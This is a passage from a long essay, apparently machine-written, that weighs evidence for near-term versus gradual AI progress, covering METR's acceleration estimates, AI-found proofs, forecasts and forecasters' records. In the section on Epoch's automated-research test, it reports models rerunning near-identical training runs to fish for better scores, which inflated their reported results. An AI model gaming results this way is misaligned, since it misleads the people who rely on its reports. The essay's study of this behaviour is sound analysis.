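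People who expect human-level AI soon worry little about fields in which AI is still weak, because of the same arithmetic. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, but in a follow-up study it found similar exponential growth in other fields. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a delay of two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one.

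This answer to the sceptics depends on similar growth on work that is hard to score, where the evidence is weaker. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's chart gives a horizon more than a hundred times longer than OpenAI's estimate for its internal research work.

Even a one-year horizon would not amount to human-level AI. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, prior knowledge of the workplace and goals that nobody can specify exactly. The trend is better evidence for a narrower prediction, that AI will complete month-long, well-specified software projects at least half the time by the end of 2027. Forecasters who expect human-level AI within a few years must also claim that such systems will speed up AI research enough to remove the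 remaining weaknesses.

### Famous problems in mathematics

METR's scale can't measure the mathematical results of 2026, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach them. The Decoder reported that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often two points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

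In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

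Specialists had failed to solve these problems for decades, and in one case for more than 150 years, so a model had no solution to imitate. The results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

The results in mathematics are weaker evidence about human-level AI in general. People had posed each question long before, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. A list of successes also doesn't show how many problems the same systems failed to solve. But AI research has many problems with clear tests too, such as how to reach a given score with less computing power, and the results make it more plausible that AI could find answers to these that people have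 missed.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

If AI systems are accelerating AI research, the developers that use them most should be improving their models faster than before. METR looked for such a speed-up at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

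METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR calls its conclusion highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

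When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

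Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Readers of the public version can examine the benchmark estimate of 1.9 but have to take the 80% largely on trust.

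Even the benchmark estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then continued at its earlier rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation for the faster pace (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). Progress at OpenAI had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun using large-scale trial and error to train models to reason. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have experienced the same one-off improvement a year later.

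This fits the public data well, and it would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. If better training explains Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic's progress should settle into a new, steady rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising.

#### How much faster the researchers would have to be

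Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers mainly improve the methods. If the two used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share in it.

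Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so output grows with the square root of each. With computing power fixed, researchers would need to do four times as much work to double their output and nine times as much to triple it.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra therefore estimates a speed-up of about tenfold. This would be like giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

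The middle step is sensitive to its assumption. If labour matters more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine shrinks to about three to five. Another METR researcher, Thomas Kwa (2026), started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The evidence supports a substantial speed-up, but it doesn't settle whether the factor is closer to two or to ten.

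The size of the speed-up matters because it could compound through recursive self-improvement. Cotra says that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### From a faster pace to a date

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to make a forecast within a week. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is about what results from attributing 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. The figure surprised them. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, all the group's forecasters expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

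They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Estimated arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
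| Apply a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which better software alone can sustain the feedback loop | During 2027 |
| Run the group's own simulation, but keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The group also makes a stronger forecast, a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the middle of 2027, its successors would have about six months to master everything else. Extrapolating past trends can't show whether that is enough time, because automated research would change the pace of progress. The group therefore relies on its simulation, which includes this effect.

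The close agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because they share much of their evidence. Several use data from Anthropic or reports by its staff, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic. Benjamin Todd, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But his calculation also extrapolates from Anthropic's data on automation.

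The February date also relies on a small and unusual part of the model. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026, and the date comes only from the runs that match that speed-up. Such a surprising measurement could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, which would have conflicted much less with the old model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

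The forecast depends most on an assumption about research taste, the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to abandon an idea. A company could replace its human researchers only if AI had this ability. The AI Futures Project's first method assumes that AI's research taste will keep improving at its recent rate. Its filtered simulation assumes even more, since in the typical run that survives the filter, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

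METR's November tests give reason to doubt that. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. METR's staff may be demanding judges, and these are only two kinds of task, but designing a useful evaluation is an ordinary part of AI research. If models' taste continues to lag, AI systems could run experiments much faster, but people would still decide which ones to run. Research would speed up until human judgement limited the pace.

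## The case for slow and uneven change

People who hold the gradual view accept most of the evidence for rapid progress, including METR's trend, the proofs in mathematics and the growing share of AI research that AI does. They dispute how quickly these gains will turn into general ability and changes outside the laboratories. The philosopher Dan Williams calls his version of this position "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics, in his sense, don't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never reproduce.

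### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed

Williams divides the near-term view into three claims. The first is that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years and greatly speed up progress. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at almost every cognitive task. The third is that these systems will transform the world very soon after arriving, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams thinks each claim may be right about where AI is heading but wrong about how fast or how far it will go.

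Someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the whole sequence. Suppose a person sees a 60% chance that a self-improvement loop starts within a few years, a 50% chance that the loop, once started, rapidly produces superintelligence, and a 40% chance that superintelligence, if it arrives, rapidly transforms the world. She gives the whole sequence only a 12% chance, but she still gives superintelligence within a few years a 30% chance.

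One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that the near-term view has a low prior probability, meaning that it should seem unlikely before anyone looks at the specific evidence. The view predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Events on that scale almost never happen, so the prediction needs exceptionally strong evidence.

Suppose the near-term view starts with a probability of 2%. Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, that rises to 29% if the events of 2026 were twenty times as likely on the near-term view as on the alternatives, but only to about 4% if they were twice as likely. People who hold the gradual view also expect rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers, so for them a new proof in mathematics is closer to the twice-as-likely case.

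The prior also depends on the choice of precedents. Economic growth in rich countries has been fairly steady for a century, which makes a sudden leap look absurd. Over a longer period, though, growth has sped up enormously. The world economy took centuries to double before the Industrial Revolution and now takes a few decades. An observer in 1750 who relied only on precedent would not have predicted this acceleration. But industrialisation took generations, which supports Williams's doubts about speed.

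Williams accepts that even if the best sceptical arguments succeed, they show only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual than the near-term view predicts.

### From invention to everyday use

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing applications, and adopting those applications, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be fast while the other two stages are slow, and most of the economic effect comes only with adoption.

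In medicine, adoption can be slow for good reasons. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on real patients, it missed about two-thirds of the cases. The program also took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its correct warnings came when doctors already suspected sepsis. After this experience, a hospital will want long trials before it relies on another program, however well that program does on a benchmark.

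Even in software, where programmers can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, extra code may not lead to more finished products, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

AI can also draw people into tasks that matter less. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, because asking about speed can give a different answer. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour. Without AI, the display would have taken much longer, but she might not have built it at all, because the project didn't need it.

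Supporters of the near-term view argue that slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not hold back AI companies, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that calculations about such obstacles will no longer matter.

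That reply is stronger on the timing of invention than on the timing of social change. Even if an AI designs an excellent drug, giving it to patients still takes time. But some dangers don't depend on wide adoption, since one laboratory with a superintelligent system could have enormous power before most firms had changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that invention will be slow.

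### Bottlenecks in research

Their argument about invention relies on Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes the whole job only about twice as fast.

Suppose coding makes up 40% of the work behind a software release, and AI makes coding three times as fast. If planning, review and testing take as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

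In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that AI can do would barely raise the overall pace. The effect depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't do. If 90% of the work were a hundred times faster, research would move about nine times as fast, and if 99% were, about fifty times. The share AI can do isn't fixed, because AI companies are trying to automate the remaining bottlenecks.

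OpenAI accepts part of the bottleneck argument. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who write code faster and run more experiments, but cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

In Ege Erdil's version of the argument, research needs experiments as well as thought, because new training methods have to be tested on scarce chips. Ajeya Cotra's square-root formula allows extra labour to make up for limited computing power indefinitely. With the same computing power, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much output. Erdil thinks labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other than that. If so, a company with a million AI researchers would soon have more ideas than it had the computing power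 to test.

Erdil extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". The Industrial Revolution required engines, but also changes in farming, transport, finance and law. Full automation likewise requires clever software, but also chips, power stations, robots and practical experience in thousands of occupations. This helps explain why Erdil's median forecast for full automation is as late as 2040, even though he considers current progress fast.

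The near-term reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They catch mistakes before a run starts, test ideas on small models and choose more informative experiments, and AI could learn to do all of this. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year. Nobody has shown where the limit lies, and Erdil himself forecasts a substantial chance that software alone will be enough.

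### How much faster are Anthropic's researchers?

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's assessment, but has since written the most detailed criticism of it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli argues that people have drawn overly strong conclusions from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several of the objections are about what could have caused the acceleration, but one applies even if METR is entirely right.

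#### Automated research and general ability

The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It assumes that this level is another milestone of AI research, so faster research will bring it closer. Many people with long timelines reject this assumption because they think progress in other fields depends on things outside the laboratory, such as data about work that nobody has recorded. METR's assessment is evidence about the automation of AI research, so it gives them no reason to abandon their view.

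Tadepalli is right about what METR measured but calls such a bottleneck "generally plausible" without showing that it exists. People who expect human-level AI soon reply that superhuman AI researchers would work on this problem, for instance by inventing systems that learn from far fewer examples. They might succeed, but AI would still need feedback from the world in some fields, and the feedback from a year-long building project arrives over a year however fast the AI thinks.

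#### Computing power for experiments

METR's assessment nearly rules out computing power for training as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that it does not rule out computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, companies have good reason to give experiments more computing power, because otherwise the extra ideas go untested.

Tadepalli estimates the effect with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. Doubling the computing power for experiments makes methods improve about 1.37 (2<sup>0.45</sup>) times as fast. Overall progress becomes only about 1.24 times as fast, because it also depends on the computing power used for training.

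This would also reduce the implied speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra's range of four to nine times as much work assumed that computing power for experiments had stayed on trend. Under her square-root formula, if computing power was twice the trend, the range halves to between two and four and a half times. Tadepalli's follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), calculates that if Anthropic raised computing power in proportion to the help its researchers get from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

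The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that it infers the increase from what a sensible company would do, without figures for what Anthropic did. METR saw internal data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't read its reasons or judge how well it dealt with Tadepalli's explanation. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks, because part of each advance depends on buying more chips.

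#### Why a sevenfold speed-up seems too high

Anthropic's staff reported the twelvefold speed-up in October by choosing an emoji in informal Slack polls. Tadepalli suspects that the form of the question inflated the answers, since few people who report being "12 times" as productive would also say "1,100% more". People may also base their answers on their best day. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's assessment in eight hours instead of an estimated working week, a fivefold speed-up, but other tasks did not go five times faster.

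Tadepalli's original account of METR's findings needed only a sevenfold speed-up, but even that has strange implications. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If the value of a team grows with the square root of its size, it takes 49 researchers at normal speed to match one who works seven times as fast. A company whose AI made its researchers that much faster should therefore be willing to lose 98% of them rather than give up the AI. By Greenblatt's formula, it should also be willing to lose 91% of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

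OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), includes a survey that asked its own researchers about such trades. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. A team that keeps 60% of its members has √0.6, or 77%, of its former strength, so the latest AI must make each member about 1.3 times as fast to compensate. The answer about computing power also implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

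The exact figures depend on how much team size matters. The table replaces the square root with other powers.

| Value of a team grows with | Staff a company would give up at a sevenfold speed-up | Speed-up implied by OpenAI's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its size | 98% | 1.3 |
| Its size to the power 0.7 | 94% | 1.4 |
| Its size | 86% | 1.7 |

Even the assumption least favourable to Tadepalli leaves a wide gap between the two companies' figures. But the survey compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total to about two, close to the minimum that Thomas Kwa inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code. A total of seven would require GPT-5.2 to have made researchers more than five times as fast, which is hard to believe of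 a model from 2025.

Asking researchers about giving up colleagues is also an unreliable measure. They may value the people they work with, or fear losing what those people know, for reasons the formula leaves out. Nobody has experience of a laboratory with 2% of its staff, so the intuition that Anthropic would refuse the trade is weak evidence too.

It is also hard to explain the full acceleration with Tadepalli's preferred causes. A labour speed-up of 1.3 and a doubling of computing power for experiments would together make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's estimate for models from all developers, but is well below the 1.9 it found for Anthropic alone. Either the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9, or labour or computing power increased by more than these figures. Tadepalli expects the true labour speed-up to be somewhat above 1.3.

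Google DeepMind's recovery is some independent evidence. In spring 2026 its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November they were competitive. Tadepalli argues that if better internal AI were decisive, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. However, the leaders may still have much stronger unreleased models, and a follower can copy ideas that others have shown to work. So the recovery is evidence against a lead that grows without limit, but weaker evidence about how much AI has helped everyone.

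### From tests to real work

If AI is close to automating research, it should be able to make a discovery without step-by-step help. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this using a recent paper that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen. The paper introduced a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave each model a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, and asked it to invent something better.

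On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar running times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, which Fable 5 described as being done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have had to check everything they reported, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

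Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method derived from a partial version of the published technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so implementing a good idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

People who expect human-level AI soon can reply that the target was unusually demanding. Epoch picked a method that had already succeeded, and many human teams with the same budget would also fail to match a particular successful paper. The test also covers only one discovery. Owen and Bye themselves call progress "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The results show that AI could not replace researchers in mid-2026, which is compatible with a forecast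 that it will in 2027.

Epoch's task still had a score to improve, as do most tests of automated research. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, for example, 18 models made 153 attempts at a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor's team tested what happens when success is harder to define. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

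*AI as Normal Technology* describes how the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When automated reviews exposed a problem, the agents added a caveat and carried on. They finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

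The study covered only two papers, too few to establish how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the research, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. A commenter on the article noted that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may have come from the software that organised the agents' work. That software could improve quickly even if the underlying models did not. The agents' weak judgement about which ideas to pursue would be harder to fix this way, and it resembles the lag in research taste that METR found in November.

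Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the standard for an Epoch employee. People who expect human-level AI soon again reply that falling short today is weak evidence about next year, particularly when models are improving quickly.

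Reliability may explain part of the gap between how AI systems perform on tests and how they perform at work, because small error rates compound over long jobs. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes twenty steps without an error only 54% of the time. Supporters of the near-term view can answer that a good agent checks its work and corrects its mistakes, as people do, and that METR's long tasks already include many steps.

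### Observations that would separate the two views

Much of the current evidence fits both the near-term view and the case for slow change. At a workshop in July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that some observers took the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More code, more experiments and higher benchmark scores will not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. Slow adoption by firms outside the AI industry won't settle it either, because people who hold the near-term view expect the decisive changes to begin inside AI laboratories.

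The two views differ more clearly about the work that is hardest to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human help. Forecasters could use these ratings to see whether AI was taking over choosing experiments as well as writing the code to run them. The ratings are subjective, and future AI systems might bypass some human tasks, but rating tasks separately makes it harder to mistake progress on the easy ones for progress on all of them.

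The following results would be informative by the end of 2028.

| What to observe | Gradual view | Near-term view |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's test, repeated with new papers that the models have not seen | Models remain well short of the human method, or people must correct their work | Models regularly match or beat the human method |
| Expert reviews of AI-written papers on open-ended questions | Experts reject most of them because of poor judgement | Experts accept them as often as papers by good human researchers |
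| Progress at a company whose computing power for experiments stays on trend | The pace settles a little above its old level | The pace keeps rising as the models improve |
| How many colleagues researchers would give up to keep the latest AI instead of having none | Roughly half | Nearly all |
| Work outside AI research that has slow feedback or few records | It improves years after AI research does | It improves within months of automated AI research |

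The last row of the table is the most relevant to Tadepalli's point about general ability. AI could pass every research test in the table and still be a poor negotiator or site manager. The gradual view would then have been wrong about research but right about the rest of the economy.

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the result will help to test the claim about research. If that system can choose its own problems and produce results that outside experts value, the bottleneck argument will be much weaker. If people still have to choose the problems and discard most of the results, the system will have sped up research tasks without removing the bottleneck.

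## Whose forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2028 or 2060. Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts there is little evidence for checking anyone's judgement. The available evidence comes from nearer-term predictions about test scores, revenue and particular occupations. Sceptics and believers have both made many such predictions, and both have missed badly.

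### The persuasion tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

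By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three were about scores on standard AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

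| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, so the experts did better by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models led to all four. If they count as a single surprise, the experts did better by a factor of only 2.5, the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between.

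The same people expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The superforecasters were therefore not just distrustful of new technology. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

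Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. This modestly supports extending a trend like METR's a few years ahead rather than overruling it on instinct.

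The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run judgement to trust. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. They don't show whether the more accurate forecasters expected AGI sooner or later than the rest, because a participant could have expected AGI in 2035 and thought it safe. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so even a correlation between accuracy and expected arrival dates might have reflected knowledge of other subjects, such as hydrogen prices.

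### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The tournament took place just before ChatGPT appeared, which partly excuses the participants. Many later forecasters, who had much more evidence, also underestimated AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, about a year after the survey, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven,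 followed in November. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone doesn't discredit the panel. According to Todd, the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, which is harder to excuse.

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. His forecasts for LEAP also turned out too low. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers. The best system scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion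 in July.

Todd concludes that company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd chose which predictions to review, and he has a view to defend. But he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, which counts in the sceptics' favour.

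Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how much AI would progress in 2025. Most followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If short timelines came from overestimating the pace of progress, this group should have predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred.

| At the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
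|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
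| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the clearest misses among them were too low. Some forecasters had a little help, because soon after the survey opened OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The group did worse on questions about society, underestimating revenue by half and greatly overestimating how much the public would worry.

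Within the group, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Dates that came too early

Believers have made their worst mistakes when they put dates on whole abilities or occupations. The broken promises of the 1950s and 1960s are part of a longer record, which *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined with a database of 257 predictions about AI. The paper used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to test two old jokes about forecasters. It found no support for the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. It found more support for the joke that AI is always twenty years away, since the most common prediction, whatever the year, was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that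 keep moving back like this are very weak evidence about the technology.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', but they later agreed that this claim came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that they had misread a column about how each prediction was made (for instance, by appeal to expert authority) as a record of who was an expert. As a result, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

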